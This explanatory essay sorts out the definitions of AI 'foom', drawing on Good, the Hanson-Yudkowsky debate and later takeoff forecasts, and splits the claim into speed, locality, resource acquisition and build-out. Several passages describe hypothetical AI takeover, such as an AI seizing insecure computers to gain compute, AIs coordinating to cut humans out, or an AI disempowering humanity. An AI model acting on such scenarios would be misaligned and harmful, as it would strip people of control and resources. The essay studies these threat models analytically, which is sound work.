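# What "foom" claims: self-improvement, resource acquisition and physical build-out, and how to test each

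## Where the word comes from and what it was meant to settle

"Foom" is an informal word for an artificial intelligence's very fast rise to abilities far beyond those of people and every other machine. It comes from debates about how quickly AI could outgrow human control. It is not an acronym. In July 2011 a reader of a wiki page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* asked for the full form, and an editor replied that foom was only shorthand for an intelligence explosion with a "hard" (very fast) takeoff. A Hindustan Times article, *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026), explains the word as the imagined sound of such an explosion.

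People now use the word in different senses. In September 2026 Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, published an essay on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion that doubts a runaway is near. Smith's introduction uses "FOOM" as another name for a "fast takeoff". Naam bases his case on a single mechanism, the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which by his estimate would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who gave the word its older, broader sense in the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), also expected that the AI would probably deliver full-scale molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build objects atom by atom and can copy themselves.

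So a reader who hears that foom is coming, or that someone has refuted it, needs to know what the speaker meant by the word. Suppose AI learns to improve itself faster and faster, but this happens in a dozen companies at once, with none of them far ahead, and even a brilliant machine has to wait years for people to build its factories. That would be foom in the loose sense but not in the 2008 sense. Related terms are no clearer. In *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay, an OpenAI employee complained that talk of self-improving AI had become "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified".

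### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea is much older than the word. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, published an early version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good supposed that engineers might first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. From then on Good expected "explosive" progress in science, which he defined as far faster than any science had ever seen.

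Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He accepted that machine intelligence might have an upper limit but thought it "odds on" that there was none, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

The version people still quote is a paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile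 enough to tell them how to control it. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes that condition when it quotes the passage. Good also forecast that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century (reproduced on organism.earth).

Good's paragraph still shapes discussion of AI safety sixty years later. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Noah Smith reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an event of this sort. But the paragraph doesn't specify how fast machines would improve. The argument over foom began with the questions it left open: how long each new design takes, how much better it is than the last, and whether one machine does the designing or thousands do, in rival laboratories that copy from each other.

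### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, collected their posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

The first exchange came in June. Hanson had estimated how fast the economy might grow after the next great innovation from earlier jumps in growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. Yudkowsky objected that a self-improving AI would break the pattern. He argued that people invented writing and science with brains whose design they could not alter, so the brain remained a "protected" level. An AI that could redesign its own code would have no such level, because improving the code would also make the AI better at redesigning it.

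On 10 November Hanson grew tired of waiting for Yudkowsky to state his argument more fully and wrote a version himself, titled "AI Go Foom". In this version, Yudkowsky argues that a machine can rewrite all of its code, while people change themselves mainly by thinking new thoughts. The smarter the machine becomes, the faster it improves. Whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts, so a single computer might go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Hanson asked whether this was close enough to be worth answering, and Yudkowsky offered a different formulation. He wrote that if an AI puts much of its output back into improving itself, the resulting curve is flat below a certain threshold and "FOOM" above it.

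Two days later Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools. It would keep the main improvements to itself and emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson wanted to know why a small team's AI should succeed at a plan that sounds absurd when a company proposes it.

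The exchange continued into December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December that most critics objected to the claim that the rise would be fast, but that Hanson objected to the claim that it would be *local*, meaning that it would happen inside one project or system without the rest of the world taking part.

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person on 29 June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The motion was about how concentrated the gains would be, with no mention of weeks, source code or nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky suggested reducing the choice to "highly centralized" or "highly decentralized".

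He also supplied the image still associated with foom, "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he cheerfully admitted stealing. In this scenario, a small team combines a few deep insights of its own with other scientists' published work. After working in the basement for a while, the team builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion.

Hanson expected machines to do most of society's thinking eventually, and he thought the economy might grow much faster as a result, with firms all over the world trading improvements. He granted that the basement scenario had some chance of coming true and that somebody ought to work on it, but he thought it unlikely because a system that started out knowing hardly anything would have to outcompete everybody else put together. He compared the idea to a Bond villain who invents a whole arsenal on a private island.

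Before the debate, 45 people in the audience favoured the motion and 40 opposed it. Afterwards, 32 favoured it and 33 opposed it, so the clearest change was that 20 fewer people took a side. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific".

The 2013 book contains the posts, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. In the report, Yudkowsky turned Good's paragraph into a question about growth rates, asking how much additional thinking power an AI gets back when it uses its thinking power to improve its own thinking. He called this the return on "cognitive reinvestment" and treated its size as an open problem.

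### Takeoff, self-improvement and compute

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A takeoff might last a week or twenty years, and might happen in one laboratory or across the whole economy. Foom, in the 2008 sense, is a takeoff that is both fast and local.

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The term does not imply acceleration, because the process would still be recursive if each round brought a smaller gain than the one before or took longer.

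*Compute* is the hardware and running time that developers use to train AI, run it and do experiments. It matters because it is scarce. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think-tank, said in an article carried by the Hindustan Times that AI companies must divide limited data-centre capacity between paying customers, training future models and open-ended research. The basement scenario assumed that this scarcity would hardly matter. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes recalls the typical version from a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superhuman in days or weeks, or perhaps months.

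AI can improve because developers have more or better chips, which is hardware progress, or because they get more out of the chips they have, which is software progress. The same article illustrates the difference with an experiment. In 2019 OpenAI needed 168 hours on 32 advanced chips to train its language model GPT-2. Early in 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a chatbot of about the same ability in three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours compared with more than 5,000 for GPT-2. Newer chips account for part of that drop and better methods for the rest. Karpathy then spent some months cutting the time to just over two hours, and in March handed the job to an AI agent called Autoresearch. Two days later the training time was one hour and 48 minutes, and after five more days it was one hour and 39 minutes.

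The agent's gains were fairly routine software progress, such as better starting values for the training run and a wider window of text for the model to attend to. Karpathy said he had missed them. This was AI improving AI, but the improved model, a chatbot at the level of GPT-2, is much too weak to improve the agent in turn.

### Steady and shrinking doubling times

The *doubling time* of a quantity is the time it takes to double, which is a convenient way to state a rate of growth if one knows what is doubling. On 10 December 2008 Hanson guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings by his count, to go from unimportant to world-conquering. He took Yudkowsky to be saying that this would happen in about a week, or one doubling every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that a week did not sound right, except for the last stretch, once the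 AI had nanotechnology. He imagined some years of work up to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before nanotechnology arrived. Hanson turned out to be counting something like economic output, the total capacity to get things done.

Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. In the debate, Yudkowsky explained this with the example of a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes the wheelbarrow at constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already covered, that distance doubles at regular intervals.

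In the sense that matters for foom, growth accelerates only if its doubling time shrinks. Many ordinary things, such as savings accounts, grow with a fixed doubling time, and they don't meet this condition even though each doubling adds more than the one before. The table follows two quantities that both start at 1 and take twelve months to double for the first time. The first keeps doubling every twelve months, while each doubling of the second takes half as long as the last.

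| Size reached | Steady doubling (month) | Each interval half the last (month) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 60 | 23.25 |
| 64 | 72 | 23.625 |

The two quantities look the same for the first year. By month 24, the steady one has reached 4, while the other has in theory passed every finite number, because its infinitely many intervals add up to exactly 24 months. On a graph, its curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote.

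Growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. If successive doublings take twelve months, then six, four and three (twelve divided by one, two, three, four and so on), the total time they take still grows without limit, so the curve never becomes vertical. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without an asymptote, as an important class that earlier work had neglected.

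The same paper ties the difference to the *generation time*, which is how long one round of the self-improvement loop takes. Growth towards a vertical asymptote is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every round needs a week-long training run, for example, the loop could still change the world very quickly, but it could not follow the right-hand column of the table for long.

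## Find out which definition is in use

Yudkowsky gave the fullest definition of foom on 1 December 2008, in his exchange with Hanson. He predicted that AI development would at some point bring "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM". He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "FOOM" to mean an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to deliver in a short time technology that would take people decades. He thought this technology would probably include molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might develop by ordering custom proteins over the internet from suppliers with a 72-hour turnaround.

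Each part of this definition rules something out. A rise that takes years is too slow, though Yudkowsky didn't say whether one that takes months would count. A boom shared by the whole economy doesn't count because it isn't local. Nor does a brilliant AI that can't get anything built, and Yudkowsky mocked the idea of "a little Einstein" with no robot hands. The word "probably" applies only to nanotechnology, so proof that atom-by-atom machines cannot work would remove Yudkowsky's main example but not affect the rest of the definition.

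Some readers objected that this defines a level of ability when it should define a process. A civilisation could reach molecular nanotechnology after centuries of steady work, and nobody would call that a foom. One suggested fix was to define foom as an optimisation process that keeps improving itself in an open-ended way. "Open-ended" excludes cases such as a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine), which makes itself faster once and then stops. The objection is valid for the part of Yudkowsky's passage that begins "FOOM means", but the part before it already describes a process, a fast and local increase. Many later users have kept only that earlier part.

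Ten days later, in a post called "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them and relaxed the one about speed. He still thought that a foom, if it happened at all, could be fast by human standards. But he wrote that his core argument did not depend on it taking only a week, and that a foom that took two years would still "carry the weight of the argument". He converted durations into sequential operations on a two-gigahertz processor core, about 10<sup>15</sup> in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century, and considered that whole range narrow.

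The later post also gives a starting point, which the first definition lacks. The rise begins when an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably. Yudkowsky placed this at, or probably well before, the stage where the AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory. The AI then improves until it nears the limits of the hardware it already has.

Hanson answered that if people could see the AI one year into a two-year foom, they might have a year left to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were "still talking about a local foom", and that projects had been kept secure for two years before. He was willing to stretch the timescale about a hundredfold, but he still held that the foom would happen within a single project.

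Neither definition requires disaster, so someone who expects a fast, local rise and thinks it will go well still believes in foom. In the same list, Yudkowsky distinguished a default foom, which produces an AI with the wrong values, from a desired one, in which the builders have guaranteed that the AI keeps the right values through every change it makes to itself.

### Stricter and looser versions

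In 2014 Hanson restated the idea he doubts as a "local explosion". In this scenario, a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine so weak that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat it. Within a short time, perhaps weeks, the machine becomes so powerful that it easily takes over the world. This version defines the start and end of the machine's rise by whom it can beat. It also specifies that the project is small. If a company that already owned a tenth of the world's computers pulled ahead of everyone else, that would be local in Yudkowsky's sense but would hardly fit Hanson's description.

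Jacob Cannell, an engineer who also doubts foom, uses a stricter definition. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he describes an AI that goes from the ability of a single person to that of human civilisation in days or hours, and then "dismantles" humanity, either by disempowering people or by using their atoms for something else. Cannell thinks this is possible but unlikely. He concentrates on it because people would get only one try at controlling such an AI. His version allows less time than Yudkowsky's and includes the disaster, so a good argument against it may not rule out a foom that takes a year.

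Other people use foom as a synonym for either "hard takeoff" or "intelligence explosion". A hard takeoff lasts minutes, days or months, while a "soft" one lasts years or decades. An intelligence explosion is named by analogy with a nuclear pile going critical. People who distinguish the two call any sudden, rapid gain in ability a hard takeoff, and call it an intelligence explosion only if self-improvement causes it. Some people also say casually that an AI that is already clever and influential "goes foom", meaning that it rises rapidly to some higher level. They haven't said where the rise starts or whether the AI leaves its rivals behind.

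### Definitions that someone could measure

Forecasters who want something they can check usually define takeoff by the calendar, by economic output or by the pace of research.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He counts from the point when a system matches a typical adult who has access to modern information and tools. The system later passes the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement, and then equals the combined intellect of humanity. On this scale, Yudkowsky's two-year foom is a moderate takeoff, and the "weeks" in his first definition fall between fast and moderate.

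In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that measures world economic output rather than intelligence. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. For example, if output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and then doubled again during 2035, the takeoff would be slow. If output grew at ordinary rates until the end of 2034 and then doubled in 2035, it would be fast. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Cunningham (2026), quotes the test in a catalogue of terms from Good's 1965 paper to the present.

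Christiano's "slow" is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. In 2008 Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every fifteen years, or grew a little under 5 per cent a year. A slow takeoff would bring four years of growth at about four times that rate, and then a year of 100 per cent growth.

The numerical test also leaves out how widely the growth is spread, because it uses only total world output. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as more like a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one as a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. Under the numerical test, a boom among fifty competing companies would count as fast if it came abruptly enough, even though it wouldn't be local.

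Economists have used lower thresholds. In Cunningham's catalogue, William Nordhaus uses the term "singularity" for growth above 20 per cent a year, and Tom Davidson uses "explosive growth" for growth above 30 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months. That would transform the world, but an economy could grow this fast without any AI being far smarter than other AIs.

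Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, prefers to look at physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra would measure how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, these fields then make in each calendar year.

On the view Cotra calls fast, AI first improves itself through software for some months while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months, weeks or days, it produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the view she calls slow, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical side of AI, including chipmaking, so the speed-up is more gradual and people can see it coming. Even then, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. The sceptics she describes expect AI to make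 research modestly faster, or only to keep it from slowing down. So two people can agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2028 and disagree completely about what 2030 will be like.

The fourth yardstick is the pace of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, so policymakers will probably meet this definition most often. If better software alone drives the acceleration, Chan and colleagues call it a *software-driven intelligence explosion*. They single out this version because developers can use improved software for research almost at once,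 whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

This definition is much easier to satisfy than Yudkowsky's. Two years of progress in six months, a fourfold speed-up, would arguably qualify, as would ten years of progress in a week. The definition also doesn't require one developer to pull ahead of the rest. Chan and colleagues treat new physical technology as a likely consequence of the explosion but don't include it in the definition. They also allow that superhuman AI might not speed technology up much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

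### Smooth and sharp

The words "slow" and "fast" are also confusing. Christiano uses "slow takeoff" to mean one without a sudden jump, but many people hear a claim about how long it will be until powerful AI arrives. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post by Raemon, argues that this misunderstanding has wasted a great deal of time and could mislead policymakers. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

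A smooth takeoff may well finish before a sharp one. If people use AI for AI research as soon as it is of any use, each gain helps produce the next, and progress speeds up early. In a sharp takeoff, AI does little for its own development until near the end. Suppose that in one scenario AI does a growing share of the research from 2025 onwards and far surpasses people in 2030, and in another it contributes almost nothing until 2036 and then makes all the same progress in a month. In Christiano's terms, the first takeoff is the slow one. He concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, and Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous.

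One reader of Raemon's post had always taken "fast" to describe the slope of the curve, and suggested stating separately whether the rise is rapid or gradual and whether it begins soon or late. That would clear up most of the confusion. A smooth curve can also be steep. If a quantity's doubling time halves at every step, its curve is smooth but almost vertical at the end.

### How hours became years

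Long-time followers of the subject sometimes complain that newcomers don't realise "takeoff" used to mean something faster. One of them cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has begun building a ring around the sun by 1 February. The typical scenario Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 1*, which takes days, weeks or perhaps months, dates from the same period. Most people in those discussions would have considered a takeoff lasting several years slow.

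Now the word covers much longer periods. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam describes a fast takeoff as reaching superintelligence in "a year, months, or even days", so the longest case is hundreds of times the shortest. Part of the change comes from where people start counting. Alexander's later essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's scenario as taking anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. An AI might take three years to go from a useful assistant to an independent researcher, and three weeks to go from there to superintelligence. Someone could report either number as the length of the same takeoff.

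The old meaning is still in use. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Noah Smith describes an AI that becomes godlike "nearly instantaneously" once it passes some threshold, which is faster than Chan and colleagues require. Smith also points out that within three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems too hard for all human mathematicians combined, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. Three years is not far from the two that Yudkowsky was prepared to accept, but this example fails his definition on other grounds, because the leap was in mathematics and several companies' models were improving at the same time.

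### What "recursive self-improvement" covers

People often explain foom by saying that AI will improve itself, but "self-improvement" is ambiguous too. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two researchers at an organisation that measures what AI models can do, attributes a lot of confusion about the term to conflicting definitions. The term refers to some kind of feedback, but people disagree about what kind and how much should be required.

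Naam sorts the possibilities into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI does progressively more of the work by itself but still faces diminishing returns. Type 5 is a runaway loop to superintelligence, which would require increasing returns. Naam sees real progress on the first two types, since AI already helps researchers and engineers, and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He finds no clear evidence of Type 3, despite some strong claims by Alibaba, and none of Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough.

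People who use the term most broadly would count everything on that list. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. Cunningham quotes two versions from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The "prosaic" version is a compounding increase in the productivity of AI laboratories, and the "maximalist" version is an AI smart enough to design its own successor without help.

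Dean Ball draws nearly the same line in *Iron Makes Iron*. *Weak recursion*, the normal way for technology to develop, means that a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make iron or railways carried the rails for new railways. *Strong recursion*, in which a technology plans and develops its successor autonomously, has never happened as far as anyone knows. Yudkowsky defended a similar distinction in 2008 against people who told him that humanity had been going through a foom for ages.

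The definition in use can change how a piece of news sounds. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Ball considers this good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind, because he suspects that people still specify the tasks. Recursive self-improvement has therefore begun by Clark's prosaic definition but not by the maximalist one. Even the maximalist kind would fall within Naam's Types 2 to 4 if its gains shrank from round to round.

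Definitions also differ in which part of the system changes. *recursive self improvement is three different things* separates improvements to the software around a model, which breaks tasks into steps and gives the model tools, from improvements to the research process that produces new models. The post reserves the name "classical foom" for a third kind, in which the model understands its own workings well enough to redesign them. One reader replied that the first two kinds seem to share the same bottlenecks. That objection is reasonable, but the third kind is distinct, because AI could still speed up the ordinary work of designing and training new models even if no model could rewrite its own insides.

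### The definitions side by side

The table sets out the main definitions. "Open" means that the definition leaves the matter undecided.

| Definition | Speed | Starting point | Locality | End state | Physical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1 December 2008 | Weeks or hours | Open | One project or system | Far smarter than anything else | Decades of technology in a short time, probably nanotechnology |
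| Yudkowsky, 11 December 2008 | Two years is fast enough | Strong, sustained self-improvement | One project or system | Near the limits of current hardware | Open |
| Hanson's "local explosion", 2014 | Weeks, for example | Usually loses to one person with the usual tools | One project with a tiny share of world resources | Easily takes over the world | Open |
| Bostrom's fast takeoff, 2014 | Minutes to days | A typical adult with modern tools | Open | Superintelligence | Open |
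| Christiano's fast takeoff, 2018 | Output doubles in one year before it has doubled over four | Open | Open | Open | World output is the measure |
| Cannell | Days or hours | One person's ability | One system | Civilisation's ability, then humanity loses power | Open |
| Cotra's fast view | Centuries of technology in months or less | AI does all of scientists' intellectual work | Open | Open | Physical technology is the measure |
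| Chan and colleagues | Years of AI progress in months or less | Open | Open | Open | A likely consequence, outside the definition |
| Smith | Nearly instantaneous | An unspecified threshold | Open | Godlike | Open |

Only Yudkowsky's first definition requires both a single project and new physical technology. Someone who switches definitions mid-argument can seem to have proved or refuted much more than they have. For example, evidence that AI companies are close in ability counts against foom under the first three definitions but doesn't directly bear on the one Chan and colleagues use.

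### Five questions for the speaker

The columns of the table can serve as questions. A speaker who has thought about foom should be able to answer most of them in a sentence each.

1. How long does it take? "Soon" and "suddenly" are no use here, because people apply both to anything from an hour to a decade. Ask for a number, and ask whether the pace keeps rising along the way or is merely high. If the answer comes as a doubling of world output or as years of research per calendar year, leave it in those units, since a high rate of research need not mean a high rate of economic growth.

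2. When does the clock start? Some forecasters start it very late. One definition in Cunningham's catalogue, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, has AI replace every human researcher at a company with thirty equally able systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. That is 900 times the original research labour on the first day. Cotra, by contrast, has a milestone called "adequacy", where machines can only just keep a field going with no people in it, and a later one called "supremacy", where removing the people would raise output. A takeoff that starts at adequacy will look longer than one that starts at supremacy, even if two forecasters expect exactly the same events.

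3. Who takes part? The answer might be one team, one large company, a few companies that copy one another, or the whole economy. If the speaker says "one project", find out whether it starts small, as in Hanson's version, or already has a large share of the world's computers.

4. Where does it end? The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several endpoints that people have in mind when they say how long is left. They include an AI with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everybody's death. An OpenAI employee quoted in the same post complains that some people say humanity will be "no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something much milder.

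5. What has changed in the physical world by then? The answer may be nothing at all, if the speaker means only that a program in a data centre has become very intelligent. It may also be new medicines, robot factories or nanotechnology, and each of these needs evidence of its own.

If a speaker doesn't answer one of the questions, it is best to leave that answer blank. Filling it in from the 2008 definition can lead to arguing against a claim the speaker didn't make.

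### Trying the questions on two quotations

The first quotation, from the Hindustan Times article, reports that some people think recursive self-improvement would "in short order lead to a superintelligent AI". The article calls this "fast take-off" or "going foom". Timing starts when an AI can create its own successor with no human involvement, so this is Clark's maximalist sense. It ends at superintelligence, which the pessimists in the article expect to be beyond human control. "In short order" could mean a week or three years. The article describes a single model producing its next version, but doesn't suggest that rival companies must fall behind or mention factories or new technology.

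This is an intelligence explosion in the loose sense. To judge it, a reader needs evidence on how much of AI research can be automated and whether automation would speed it up. How quickly a power station can be built hardly matters unless a lack of power would hold the research back. The article adds that a self-improving AI would probably face speed limits, at least at first.

The second comes from Der Spiegel (2026). The German magazine describes algorithms that set their own goals and optimise themselves, then says, "Its performance could increase dramatically", and adds that researchers were already calling this "foom" in 2008. The passage gives a rough starting point but no timescale or end state, and no information about who takes part or what gets built. The date could also mislead readers, because anyone who looks up the 2008 definition will find a timescale of weeks or hours, a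 single project and probably nanotechnology, and may assume that the magazine meant all of it. The quoted sentence would be true even if ten companies' models improved themselves at a similar rate and became much better over five years.

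## Split the package into separate claims

Yudkowsky's prediction of 1 December 2008 bundles several claims together, and evidence for one of them may have little bearing on the rest. Five sentences cover the whole bundle:

1. *Acceleration.* AI takes over more and more of AI research, and the research speeds up as a result.
2. *Speed.* AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in weeks or less.
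3. *Locality.* This rise happens inside one project, which leaves everyone else behind.
4. *Resource acquisition.* The system, or whoever owns it, gains a large share of the world's compute, money, energy, materials or labour.
5. *Physical build-out.* Soon after the rise, the new intelligence produces physical technology and infrastructure on a large scale.

People often word the speed claim as "the acceleration runs its course in weeks", which can be true only if research accelerates. The wording above could be true even if AI contributed nothing to its own development, for example if human researchers found one missing trick and AI capabilities rose within weeks. With this wording, none of the five claims implies any other, although some make others more likely.

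### Where the claims come apart

Hanson accepts a version of acceleration and rejects locality. In the debate he expected machine intelligence to come from emulations, which are software copies of individual human brains. He thought the leading project could hardly be more than a year ahead, and that it would start selling copies as soon as they cost less than human workers, because the revenue would be too large to resist. He thought the leader might make trillions but would not take over the world. Yudkowsky described the result as an economy that doubles every month instead of every sixteen years. Hanson saw this as a single jump to a faster steady rate. He thinks growth processes usually "add up to exponential growth", with rare jumps, so he doesn't expect doubling times to keep shrinking.

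Even without locality, people could lose their share of the world's resources. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he feared non-local fooms too, because AIs "would have no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out". Hanson replied that the AIs would need legal and economic institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily get rid of people without damaging those institutions.

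*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the clearest case for build-out without an intelligence explosion. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do people's intellectual work at a competitive cost, but that there is no other new technology and no self-improvement to superintelligence. He still concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The machines only need to be good enough to replace workers, because extra factories are now pointless without more workers to run them. If he is right, refuting every argument for an intelligence explosion would not rule out rapid growth driven by robots that build more robots.

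The reverse can also happen, at least for a while. On Cotra's fast view, described in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, AI's intellectual abilities would climb steeply and smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Physical technology, which is mostly what people outside the AI companies would notice, would stay nearly flat at first. During that stretch, anyone who looked for new materials or spacecraft as evidence of an explosion would conclude that nothing was happening.

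A fast rise doesn't need a self-improvement loop either. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book includes a case in which a slowly improving AI suddenly gets ten thousand times as much computing power, perhaps by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by people may produce big enough leaps before recursive self-improvement begins.

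Physical technology can also affect locality. A group that writes better software still buys its chips and electricity from outsiders, which limits what its own improvements can do for it. Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate compares this to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If a fraction *f* of a group's performance depends on some capability, and the group becomes *n* times better at it, overall performance rises by a factor of

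1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*].

If software accounts for half of the group's performance and the group becomes a thousand times better at software, its performance doesn't quite double. Molecular nanotechnology would remove this limit, because the group could make its own chips and solar cells on site. Hanson answered that there is no law of increasingly local production, and that big central plants are often cheaper.

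The table gives the link between each pair of claims.

| Pair | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, speed | Acceleration makes speed likelier | The loop could still take years, and extra hardware could bring a fast rise without it |
| Acceleration, locality | Nearly independent | It depends on whether projects share or copy improvements |
| Acceleration, resource acquisition | Likelier mainly if the rise is local | If all projects gain equally, their relative shares stay the same |
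| Acceleration, build-out | Acceleration makes build-out likelier | Smarter AI designs better machines, though Binder's case doesn't need it |
| Speed, locality | Speed makes locality likelier | Rivals have less time to catch up |
| Speed, resource acquisition | Speed makes it slightly likelier | Others have less time to react, but the project has less time to earn money |
| Speed, build-out | Nearly independent | A power station takes time to build however quickly its designer became clever |
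| Locality, resource acquisition | Locality makes it likelier | A lone leader has something nobody else can sell, but a government could still shut it down |
| Locality, build-out | Depends on the technology | Nanotechnology would favour a single project, while ordinary construction needs many suppliers |
| Resource acquisition, build-out | Each makes the other likelier | Building takes materials and energy, and then supplies more of both |

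The faster the machines think, the more their speed favours locality. If the first emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, a country that got them one day late would be almost three years behind in thinking time.

Sometimes two claims are needed to support a third. Cotra argues that the first country to develop human-level AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons. That argument needs both a lead in AI and a rapid build-out. Build-out can be enough by itself if one country starts earlier than another. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, even if both countries use equally good AI.

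### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom analyses the speed of a takeoff with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort spent making a system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance is high for human organisations. People work very hard to improve them, but the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance might be low for AI, because a project could buy much more hardware or find the last insight that makes everything else work.

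The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that a takeoff will be fast, but it makes some assumptions visible. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. For the doubling time to shrink, recalcitrance has to fall as the AI gets smarter. Which of these happens depends on the returns to research effort.

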